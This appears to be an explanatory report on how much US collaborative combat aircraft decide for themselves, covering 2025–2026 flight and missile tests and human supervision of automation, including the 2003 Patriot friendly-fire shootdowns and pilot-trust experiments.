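Each aircraft has flight-control software, which keeps it stable, and mission autonomy software, which determines where to fly and what to do there. The Air Force has written a common standard for mission software, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so that it can buy the software separately and replace it without redesigning the aircraft. Saab keeps flight-critical and tactical software apart on the Gripen E for similar reasons, but the Air Force has gone further by setting a common standard.

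In February 2026, Anduril flew a YFQ-44A with two different mission autonomy programs on a single flight. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and worked through a series of test tasks. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's own program, Lattice, which completed the same tasks before the landing. ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026), a reprint of Anduril's announcement, does not compare how the two programs flew. The YFQ-42A had its first mission autonomy test the same month with a third program, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick.

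How much a collaborative combat aircraft decides for itself depends on the software it is carrying that day. Two software packages could carry out the same order differently, so a pilot who has learned what to expect from one may misjudge the other.

Companies also describe broader abilities in their software than any one flight has tested. Shield AI writes in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) that Hivemind can carry out tactics with other aircraft and respond to unexpected conditions. The flight covered integration with the aircraft, mid-flight mission changes and "initial operational behaviors". In June, the Air Force awarded Shield AI a production contract, under which the company will develop ways for several aircraft to fight together "under human supervision" (Shield AI, 2026).

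### One mission from take-off to landing

The table combines test results with statements from the Air Force and one of its test pilots. The entry for formation flying is partly inference.

| Part of the mission | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Acts alone once told to go | Presses a button |
| Formation | Acts within set limits | Sets the position and spacing |
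| Patrol | Acts within set limits | Sets the area and the task |
| Combat manoeuvre | Acts within set limits | Orders the task |
| Target selection | Waits for a command | Chooses or approves the target |
| Weapon release | Waits for a command | Decides on release |
| Landing | Acts alone once told to return | Presses a button |

Take-off and landing are the most automated parts of the mission, but they involve little autonomy. A company spokesperson told Janes that the operator launched the YFQ-44A on its first flight by pressing a button, and that the aircraft then flew the planned path and landed on its own. This is level 6 on McDaniel's scale because the machine waits for a command. The software then follows a procedure with few choices. Test flights are still risky despite this automation, and one YFQ-42A has crashed.

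An uncrewed wingman needs authority to correct its own position in formation, because the corrections are too small and frequent for a person to approve. If two jets are flying side by side at 250 metres a second and one speeds up by 1 percent, it will be 150 metres ahead after a minute. A person can reasonably choose where the uncrewed jet should fly and how close it may come to the other jet, and leave the throttle to the software.

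A patrol gives the software more to decide. In the YFQ-42A's February test, an operator on the ground switched on the autonomy mode from a console, then spent more than four hours sending commands for the software to carry out, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). The company reports "high accuracy" but does not list the commands, so the flight is better evidence of endurance and a working link than of good judgement on patrol.

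In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, illustrates such judgement by imagining a patrol area where one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route without much thought. An agent has many more possible routes to consider, and it may cut across the corner to cover more ground instead of following the new boundary. Both routes may satisfy the order if the operator never specified whether coverage or distance from the closed corner matters more.

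Combat manoeuvring divides decisions in the same way but leaves less time to make them. A person orders the aircraft to intercept or defend, and the software chooses the turns, speeds and altitudes. The flights of the X-62A and the Gripen E suggest that learned agents can manoeuvre well, but safety pilots on board those aircraft could disconnect the agents, whereas a CCA's operator can do so only over a radio link.

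Search, an officer writing in a personal capacity, expects that an agent could one day control the aircraft from engine start until it returns to base, "except for target selection and weapon employment". The Air Force's official promise covers the release of weapons but does not mention target selection. A person who decides whether to fire at a particular aircraft also makes the final decision on the target. But software may have picked that aircraft out of twenty others, and the operator may never have looked at the rest.

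### Orders from an F-22

The Air Force wants fighter pilots to command CCAs from the air, starting with F-22 pilots. In the first test, on 21 October 2025 over the Nevada Test and Training Range, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger through a mock mission. The MQ-20 is an older General Atomics jet that has stood in for CCAs for more than five years. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) and Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) give that date, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit* gives 17 October.

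General Atomics' autonomy software flew the MQ-20, although headlines about the pilot "controlling" the drone suggest that the pilot steered it. The pilot gave orders through a tablet, which worked with a computer module that lets the F-22 run additional software, and a data link carried the orders to the drone. The companies paid for the flight themselves and released few details of the mission. The flight showed that the connection worked, which mattered because the F-22 is a 1990s design that wasn't built to command drones.

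In February 2026 General Atomics announced a second flight, made with the Air Force from Edwards Air Force Base. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) reports that the F-22 pilot directed the MQ-20 to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and engage airborne threats. The Aviationist describes the engagements as simulated.

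These orders leave very different amounts for the software to decide. A new waypoint sets the destination, and the software flies the aircraft there. A patrol order sets the area but not the route. An order to engage a threat could let the software choose its approach and distance and decide when it is ready to fire. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said the software had used onboard sensors "to make independent decisions", but the announcement doesn't identify any of them.

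In the summer of 2026, both types of CCA flew beside crewed fighters. An F-35A flew in formation with a YFQ-44A in July, and the General Atomics aircraft flew with an F-35A and an F-15E. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, notes that the crewed fighters did not control the drones on these flights. Pictures of them together are therefore not evidence that the pilots were commanding the drones. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, described actual teaming trials in September as still to come.

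In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a purpose-built CCA for the first time. The pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into what the Air Force called dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force compares the pilot to a quarterback in American football, who calls the play while teammates run it.

An F-22 pilot flies alone and is already busy, so orders to a drone have to be high-level. Search suggests that a pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to send a drone an instruction only once every five minutes. At 250 metres a second, the drone would cover 75 kilometres between instructions. An operator with little else to do could send far more detailed commands, but a person on the ground may know less about the fight. One person can fly more drones by deciding less about each. Search puts the number at one if the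 person is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if the drones are patrolling fixed areas.

The aircraft have also begun to work together. Several CCAs flew in formation under Hivemind software on 26 October 2026, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) adds that they carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. The flight with the F-22 three weeks earlier involved only one drone. Aircraft in a group need to divide the work, for instance by having one track a target while another moves into position, and they have to keep clear of each other as they do so. Flying such tactics doesn't show that the aircraft could beat an opponent with them, because an agent can carry out a manoeuvre perfectly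 when the enemy's position makes it a poor choice.

Larger exercises could test that. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that CCAs would join Exercise Emerald Flag, which would test how they work with crewed aircraft and other forces. The article was published before the exercise, so it contains no results. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* later reported that four CCAs were taking part in their largest evaluations so far. In a crowded exercise, unlike a planned flight over an empty range, the software also has to deal with decisions made by people outside the CCA team.

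### The missile shot and two official statements

The Air Force announced on 15 July 2026 that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Earlier flights had carried inert missiles to check how the aircraft handled with them, and further tests had checked that the aircraft passed an operator's commands to the weapon correctly. The shot added a real release, but because the target existed only as data, the test could not show whether the aircraft would find and identify a real target or whether the missile would hit it.

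U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* contains two statements that seem to conflict:

- "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons."
- CCAs "can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

The service itself makes the first statement and adds that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". The second comes from General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes.

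Firing a missile takes several steps, and only one of them is the decision to fire. The pilot or the software must select a target, fly to within range, give the missile the target's position and speed, release it at a suitable moment and usually keep sending it corrections. If a pilot picks out one aircraft and orders an attack, the software can do the rest without having decided to attack. This is action by consent, with one approval covering several steps.

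The phrase "pilot-defined parameters" could also describe a much broader permission. Suppose a pilot tells the drone to fire at any hostile fighter inside a certain area during the next ten minutes. The pilot has still made a decision and set its limits, but the software determines which aircraft are hostile fighters. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of friendly and civilian aircraft, and 50 of them pass through the area, it will probably flag at least one. A pilot who must approve each shot has a chance to catch the mistake, but one who approved all shots in advance can catch it only if the software reports each target before firing and leaves time to cancel.

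The two arrangements would differ most clearly if the drone lost its radio link. A drone that needs approval for each shot cannot fire if it loses contact before getting that approval, but one with permission in advance could still fire when nobody can call off the attack. That would be hard to reconcile with the announcement's promise elsewhere that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times", so approval of each shot is the more natural reading. But the wording doesn't rule out permission in advance, and the announcement gives no example of a parameter. It also leaves out who gave the command in the test and where that person was.

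Parameters can restrict a drone's autonomy as well as expand it. A pilot might approve an attack on an aircraft 80 kilometres away when the drone needs a minute to get into position. During that minute, the target may turn for home or another sensor may identify it as friendly, but an unconditional approval would still stand. The pilot could instead require the software to ask again if 30 seconds pass, if the target changes course or if its identification becomes less certain. This would give the pilot a more useful role than approving the attack once, though each extra condition adds another possible request in a busy cockpit.

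Even when a pilot must approve every shot, the pilot's judgment depends on what the drone reports. A CCA may fly far ahead of the crewed fighter, and its radar may be the only one that can detect the target. The pilot can then check whether the attack fits the orders and whether friendly aircraft should be in the area, but cannot independently check what the radar has found. If the classifier has mislabelled an airliner as a bomber, the pilot may approve the attack.

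### Wingmen in other countries

Two other countries had already fired at real targets. In late November 2025 Turkey's Kızılelma, an uncrewed jet made by Baykar, hit a jet-powered target drone with a Turkish air-to-air missile. In December Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, made by Boeing, destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120. The Ghost Bat flew with a crewed F/A-18F, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot. These tests went further than the American one because they included finding, tracking and hitting a target, although the organisers again supplied the targets and everyone knew what they were.

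The organisers of the Australian test disclosed where the person who approved the shot was, which is unusual. Much less is public about how the software in these aircraft chooses manoeuvres, what it may do without human approval and what happens if it loses contact. A hit is good evidence that the missile and the sensors guiding it worked, but it reveals little about how decisions were divided between people and software, because a drone under tight remote control could have made the same hit as one with wide authority.

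China is the hardest to judge. It displayed several uncrewed combat jets at its military parade in September 2025, and state media have shown a GJ-11 stealth drone flying beside a crewed J-20 fighter. Such pictures, like those of the American formation flights in the summer of 2026, don't show whether the fighter's pilot is commanding the drone, a crew on the ground is steering it, or it is following a stored route. In Europe, Airbus and the American company Kratos have flown the U740 Valkyrie for the first time, Airforce Technology reports. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from this early flight about what the aircraft's software will decide.

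### When the aircraft surprises its operator

On the first live flight of the common autonomy software in one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside an area marked on a map, and work out which way to turn to stay there. An ordinary autopilot would have managed this easily by following fixed rules. The agent made what Search, who supervised the flight, calls an inappropriate turn. Search then ordered it onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn that might lead to a collision.

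Search draws the broader lesson from such flights that operators who cancel every unexpected action will lose much of the benefit of using agents. Pilots learn to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, which makes sense for software that should do only what engineers programmed it to do. But developers build agents to find solutions that a person may not think of, so some surprises will be good decisions. Search argues that an air force unwilling to allow agents any freedom should buy remotely controlled drones or more missiles instead.

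Operators therefore need a way to tell whether an unexpected action is sound or a fault. Search proposes a manual for commanding agents that would apply to every aircraft using the same software. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may differ greatly from how hard they are for a person. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission in another rectangle than to the same mission in an irregular area. The manual would also give the probability, drawn partly from simulators, that the agent behaves as intended under particular conditions. It would count a task as harder when the operator can rarely send commands. According to Search, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is too general for such detail.

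How an operator should respond to a surprise depends on how often surprises are faults and how much harm a fault does. Suppose that of an agent's 1,000 decisions, 5 are faults and 100 are sound but unexpected. If every fault also surprises the operator, about 5 percent of the 105 surprises are faults. An operator who overrides every surprise stops 5 faults and cancels 100 good decisions, which is worthwhile only if a fault does more than 20 times as much harm as a needless override. On a patrol far from other aircraft, a fault may only waste some fuel, so the operator should probably wait. Close to a crewed fighter, a fault could kill someone, so the operator should intervene at once.

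These probabilities would be hard to keep accurate. Search acknowledges that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data could still make an error because of a bug in the latest update. The Air Force designed its software standard to allow quick updates, and each update could make the previous figures wrong. Sensor data may also be worse in combat than in the simulator that produced the figures.

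A more basic objection is that an unpredictable turn near other aircraft is dangerous even if it is a good one, because pilots avoid each other by anticipating what the others will do. Suppose two jets fly side by side 150 metres apart, roughly the 500 feet that training rules typically require. If one makes a level 5 g turn towards the other, it will cross the other's path in about two and a half seconds, and delays on the radio link would leave even less time to react. By McDaniel's estimate, an attentive pilot would need about a second just to step in, and a busy one would probably be too late. A manual would not help an operator judge in that time whether the turn was a good one.

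Search partly accepts this and writes that an agent that saves a pilot by distracting an enemy could also cause a collision with a friendly aircraft. The wrong turn supports the objection at least as well as it supports the manual, because Search had other traffic to worry about and did not wait to find out whether the agent had a good reason for it.

The two positions are compatible if the agent may surprise people only where there is room for it. Commanders could reserve a block of airspace for the drones, set a minimum distance from crewed aircraft and let the software choose its own maneuvers within those limits. But the agent on Search's flight was having trouble with that kind of limit, so something other than the agent would have to enforce it. Drones could also send their intended paths to friendly aircraft before turning, just as fighters with Auto ACAS share their planned escape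 maneuvers. Their moves would then be predictable to friendly aircraft but still hard for an enemy to guess, as long as the data link worked.

An expert was on call during Search's tests, but that isn't possible for every flight. The Air Force has begun giving the aircraft to the people who would use them in war. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise with the YFQ-44A in which members of an operational unit, instead of engineers or test pilots, prepared and controlled the aircraft on every flight. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, defended this early start by saying that an "85% solution" today is better than a perfect one that never arrives. If aircraft introduced this early still make turns that nobody can explain, their operators will have to decide which turns to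 stop.

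## Can a pilot supervise automation and take back control in time?

To stop an uncrewed aircraft's bad turn, an operator has to notice it, recognise it as bad and act before it does harm. A person with a veto is a good safeguard when there are minutes to think and some independent way to check the machine. When there are only seconds, someone who has spent hours watching a system work properly is likely to step in too late or accept its mistake. In 2003, ground-based Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft even though people were in charge of the batteries. Researchers have since tested ways to improve supervision, mostly in simulators.

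### Six seconds to cancel

Suppose an uncrewed wingman warns its supervising pilot that it will fire in six seconds unless the pilot cancels. The times in this table are invented.

| Step | Attentive pilot | Pilot busy for two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing something else | 0 s | 2 s |
| Noticing the warning | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Understanding which target it means | 2 s | 2 s |
| Deciding whether the shot is right | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
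| Pressing the button | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 5.5 s | 7.5 s |

The attentive pilot cancels with half a second to spare, but the busy pilot is 1.5 seconds too late to veto the action. McDaniel estimates that a watchful pilot can step in after about a second, but this assumes the pilot already knows what fault to look for. Here the pilot also has to work out whether the machine is wrong.

Few fighter pilots could watch one display all the time. This pilot might look at the wingman's display for two seconds, look elsewhere for four, and repeat. A warning at a random moment would then leave enough time only if the pilot was already looking or would look within half a second. Those moments make up 2.5 seconds of every six, so the pilot could stop a bad shot only about 42 percent of the time.

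With ten seconds' warning, the same pilot could always cancel in time, because the pilot never looks away for more than four seconds and the margin would be 4.5. A louder alarm would help much less, because it shortens only the time taken to notice the warning. If an unusual situation takes five seconds to understand instead of two, even an attentive pilot will miss a six-second deadline.

### Attention, skill and automation bias

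Automation can also weaken the skills of the person who supervises it. Writing about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to do the rest, monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to find the fault, and manual skill deteriorates without use. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot the setting and swung back and forth around it. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may start to perform like an inexperienced one.

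Automation takes over the routine work people would have practised on and leaves them the hardest moments. For example, an agent might fly nearly all of a pilot's turns and then fail in a steep dive close to another jet. The pilot would then have to take over an aircraft that is harder to fly than it was in any of those turns. *The Ironies of Automation* (Human Factors 101, 2020) points out that switching from monitoring to controlling also takes time.

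Attention can fall as automation gets better. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) describes an experiment in which non-pilots served as crew on a simulated reconnaissance flight. When a simple autopilot flew from one waypoint to the next, 70.3 percent passed a question testing their awareness of the situation. When the autopilot also avoided collisions, 44.4 percent did. The second autopilot led to less damage to the aircraft, but its crew were less ready to take over.

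An operator with automation bias sees the machine's output but accepts it without enough checking. This is often sensible. If a classifier is right 99 times in 100 and an operator working alone is right 95 times, an operator who always accepts its answer will make fewer mistakes than one who always overrules it when they disagree. To do better than the machine, the operator has to recognise the one wrong answer in 100, which usually takes information the machine did not have or use.

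### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors at the hostile ones. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode it fires only with an operator's consent, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the launch. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and much more crowded airspace, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to carry out each step of an engagement.

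By 2003, crews had learned to rely on the system. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery fired and killed both crew members. According to the British inquiry's summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), several failures combined:

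- Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent fitted them.
- The Tornado did not answer the coded radio query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a power fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler query that all allied aircraft used.
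- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a relayed radio link to headquarters and a poor picture of the airspace.

The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but neither source explains the difference. If the crew did have a minute, they had ten times as long as the pilot in the example above, so lack of time alone does not explain the mistake. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. Extra time helps a supervisor mainly when it brings new evidence, and the inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

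After this, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, Patriot falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired at once. The interceptor's own seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 while searching for the missile, and the interceptor killed the aircraft's pilot.

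Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, gives a different account, in which two batteries mistook the jet itself for a missile and the command centre ordered the launch. Newdick also cites a summary of the official investigation, which found that operators at both batteries and the command centre became more confident because their reports agreed. This agreement was weak evidence if the same fault had misled both batteries. In both accounts, people were in charge but based their decisions on a false track.

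The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 allied flights during the 30 days of fighting and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 percent, were therefore mistakes, although Patriot shot down only about one allied aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Such rare classification errors made up a large share of engagements because there were more than 4,000 allied flights for each enemy missile. An operator who looks only at the successful engagements is unlikely to learn how many are mistakes.

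There had been warnings of these errors. According to Hawley, earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach operators' training. Hawley had also warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. One of the investigators later said Hawley's old paper had "predicted everything" that happened. Hawley is describing his own foresight, and he concedes that researchers can predict the kinds of errors automation will cause much better than when or how often they will occur.

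The British inquiry called the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but the US Army's investigators thought the training standard was too low for such a lethal system. Crews had practised fixed drills more than judgement. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they had lost the skills needed to keep track of all aircraft because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A later review, also called *Ironies of Automation*, adds that taking operators out of a system does not remove human error. The overly broad criteria for identifying missiles, for example, were a human error made long before the Tornado took off.

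People also make such mistakes without automatic classification. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots flew past two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. In March 2026, apparent friendly fire brought down three US F-15Es over Kuwait. All six crew members survived, and the cause was still unknown when Newdick reported the losses the same day. Giving a person full control again would therefore not end such errors, but an automatic system can repeat one person's mistake at every battery that uses the same criteria.

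### The cost of too little trust

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, required the batteries to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is coming. The restriction did no harm because Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. In a heavier attack, many of the people the batteries were defending could have died because of it. Patriot had destroyed at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged, and probably the ninth as well.

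Switching off a useful aid carries a similar risk. A pilot who turns off Auto GCAS because of one unwanted pull-up loses its protection on every later flight, including any on which the pilot blacks out.

Both errors fit a comparison that *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) takes from earlier research, between three probabilities of success: the agent's actual one, the pilot's own, and the one the pilot believes the agent has. Suppose a pilot would win 60 percent of certain dogfights. If the agent would win 50 percent but the pilot believes it would win 80, the pilot trusts it too much and leaves it in control when taking over would be better. If the agent would win 75 percent but the pilot believes it would win 50, the pilot trusts it too little and takes over when leaving it in control would be better.

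A pilot can misjudge how good the agent is and still make the right choice about who should fly. Suppose the pilot would win 60 percent of fights and the agent 75 percent. A pilot who believes the agent would win 90 percent is still right to leave it in control, because the pilot needs to know only which of them is better at the task. However, that pilot may watch the agent less closely than they should. The 60 percent also applies to fights the pilot flies from the start, and the pilot may win far fewer after taking over halfway through.

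### Consent and explanations

Designers can make supervision easier by changing how control passes between pilot and machine. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested two such changes on 24 qualified US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. At a desktop simulator, each aviator did four tasks at once: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick and balancing fuel between tanks. Software estimated their workload from a model of these tasks. When the estimate was too high, the software either offered to take over a task or took it over without asking.

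The experiment had a 2 × 2 design, combining two types of display with two types of handover. The display either explained what the automation was doing and why, or showed much less. The handover was either voluntary, with the pilot switching the automation on after a suggestion, or forced. Every aviator tried all four combinations, so differences between individuals could not account for the results. This table gives effect sizes, which run from 0 to 1 and measure roughly how much of the relevant variation in scores was associated with the type of display or handover.

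| Measure | Effect of explanations | Effect of voluntary handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher (0.35) | No clear change |
| Awareness | Lower (0.29) | Higher (0.58) |
| Trust | No clear change | Higher (0.34) |

The best combination was voluntary handovers with the simpler display. A pilot who is already doing four jobs has to take time from one of them to read an explanation of why the machine is doing another. Vogl and colleagues had expected explanations to reduce workload and improve awareness, and the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, where they work, had called such transparency crucial in an earlier review.

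Vogl and colleagues counted it as a sign of trust when pilots looked less at a task that the automation was doing. Looking less is appropriate if the automation is reliable, but it can also be a sign of complacency. The experiment mainly tested how pilots hand a task to the automation, not how they take back control of an aircraft in an emergency. It used a simple desktop task without motion, danger or an enemy. The finding that explanations add work probably also applies in a busy cockpit, but the size of the effect may not be the same.

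Vogl and colleagues recommend that automation ask for the pilot's consent by default, give explanations on demand, and force a handover only in emergencies, such as an imminent collision. Explanations on demand suit quiet parts of a flight, such as a long patrol, and the debriefing afterwards. They would not help with the six-second warning, because a pilot with half a second to spare has no time to ask for an explanation.

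For fast decisions, pilots could instead give consent in advance, within limits. Before a fight, a pilot might allow an uncrewed wingman to evade missiles freely but not to come within a mile of a crewed aircraft. The pilot would then have minutes to make the difficult judgement, and the software would apply it within seconds. However, the pilot has to foresee the cases that matter. The pilot also needs an easy way to check the limits during flight and to see what changing one will do. Patriot's standby setting was such a limit, and it failed because an order to get ready became an order to fire. A safer design would use separate controls for getting ready and firing, and show the current mode beside them.

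### Confidence scores and attention cues

A display can also show the pilot how far to trust the machine at a given moment. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested this for the training company CAE. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots and half with almost no flying experience, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed wingmen against enemy air defences. For each of five radar sources, a tablet showed the software's confidence score that the source was a real target and not a decoy. Participants were told to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack, but they could also check the data from each wingman's sensors.

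Participants rated their trust at 3.82 out of 5 on average in missions where most scores were accurate, and 2.37 where most were misleading. They followed bad advice less often but still identified fewer targets correctly, since a pilot can know that a score is unreliable without knowing what the target is. Trust also depended heavily on how a mission began, and did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through. This is dangerous in combat, where an enemy may start jamming after the software has worked well for an hour.

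Participants in this study also learned soon after each decision whether they had been right. A pilot who attacks a distant radar may never find out for certain, so in a real war pilots could go on trusting the automation too much or too little for much longer.

Taylor describes a display for pilots to use while an agent flies their jet in combat. It showed whether the agent rated its position as offensive or defensive, its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and the next hard manoeuvre. Pilots found the first item useful, though some wanted it only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate, and a wrong figure would be worse than none. The agents' assessments also changed several times a second, so the developers had to slow the display enough for people to follow.

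Another option is to direct the pilot's attention without explaining anything. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system for this at the University of Iowa, with partial funding from DARPA's dogfighting programme. During live aerial manoeuvres, participants did combat-related tasks other than flying while an agent supposedly controlled the aircraft. The researchers recorded where the participants looked. Participants did their tasks better, trusted the agent more and had a lower workload with the system than without it.

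This experiment was closer to combat than a desktop test because the manoeuvres were live. But the agent's control was simulated, and better performance on other tasks does not show that pilots would take over sooner from a failing agent. Higher trust helps only if the agent is reliable. Still, the result fits the Army study. A cue that shows a busy pilot where to look requires less reading than a display that explains everything.

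### Training with failures

Pilots learn when to doubt a machine by seeing it fail. Suppose a function fails once in 500 flight hours and a pilot flies 200 hours a year. The pilot will see one failure every two and a half years on average, and the first may come in combat. A simulator can produce ten failures in an afternoon, but a pilot who expects them will watch for them and so appear more vigilant than on an ordinary flight. Instructors can reduce this problem by mixing rare failures into exercises that have another purpose. The Defense Science Board recommended similar training for Patriot crews, using "unbriefed surprises".

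Hawley wants trainees to face difficult cases until they understand how the system reaches its answers, and argues that automation often increases the need for training, which undercuts a common reason for buying it. The Army did add cases like the 2003 shootdowns to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Yet when it tested new Patriot software and a larger command post in 2006, friendly-fire errors were still far too frequent. The crews in that test had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the result is better evidence of poor training than of the limits of good training. Simulator training is also limited to the failures that instructors can imagine.

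Flying with the real aircraft helps too. Mark Jbeily, a US Navy tactics instructor, argues in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* that naval aviators must be able to trust drones as much as human wingmen, and will have to fly with the drones to build that trust. But a long series of smooth flights can make pilots trust a drone more than they should. Pilots would learn more if some flights included bad sensor data or a lost radio link, at a safe distance from other aircraft.

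### Supervising several wingmen

A pilot with several uncrewed wingmen also has to judge which of them to trust. Earlier laboratory research found that one unreliable aid could reduce people's trust in reliable ones beside it. In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Joseph Lyons, Janine Mator and colleagues at AFRL and two companies tested whether this happens to fighter pilots. Thirteen experienced pilots took part, using a realistic cockpit simulator, according to Dolan's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (2024).

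In Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, each pilot flew six missions with four wingmen. In four of the missions, one wingman made an error by falling behind in formation before correcting itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error, after which a battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end, the pilot chose one wingman to attack a ground target and rated how much each could be trusted.

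The unreliable wingman did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three. Whether the wingmen were all of one type or of two made no clear difference. However, the unreliable wingman did increase workload, so it could still make pilots supervise the others less well by taking up their time.

With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a real loss of trust. If trust had fallen by half a standard deviation, a moderate amount compared with the differences between pilots, a study of this size with one comparison per pilot would have detected it only about 40 percent of the time. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the work. The pilots also knew they were looking for errors, and the error was mild and easy to see. A pilot can tell which wingman is lagging, but cannot easily tell which one supplied a bad reading to a combined confidence score. This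 may be why trust stayed specific to each wingman here, while misleading scores caused more trouble in the CAE study.

Limiting the number of wingmen gives the pilot more time for each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each wingman needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, or 10 percent of the pilot's time. Four would take 40 percent. If one of the four made a dangerous mistake at a random moment, the pilot would be dealing with one of the other three about 30 percent of the time, and would need another 15 seconds on average to finish. That delay is far too long if the pilot has six seconds to respond, but harmless if the pilot has two minutes.

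A fixed limit for all missions would therefore make little sense. Search's range, from one drone with a joystick to hundreds on patrol, reflects how often each drone needs a person. How quickly the person must respond matters as much. A pilot might safely supervise ten wingmen searching separate areas of empty sea, but only one that is about to fire near friendly aircraft. When one wingman reaches that point, the others would need simple standing orders, such as to hold position and keep weapons off, until the pilot has time for them again.

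## How can the reliability of these systems be shown?

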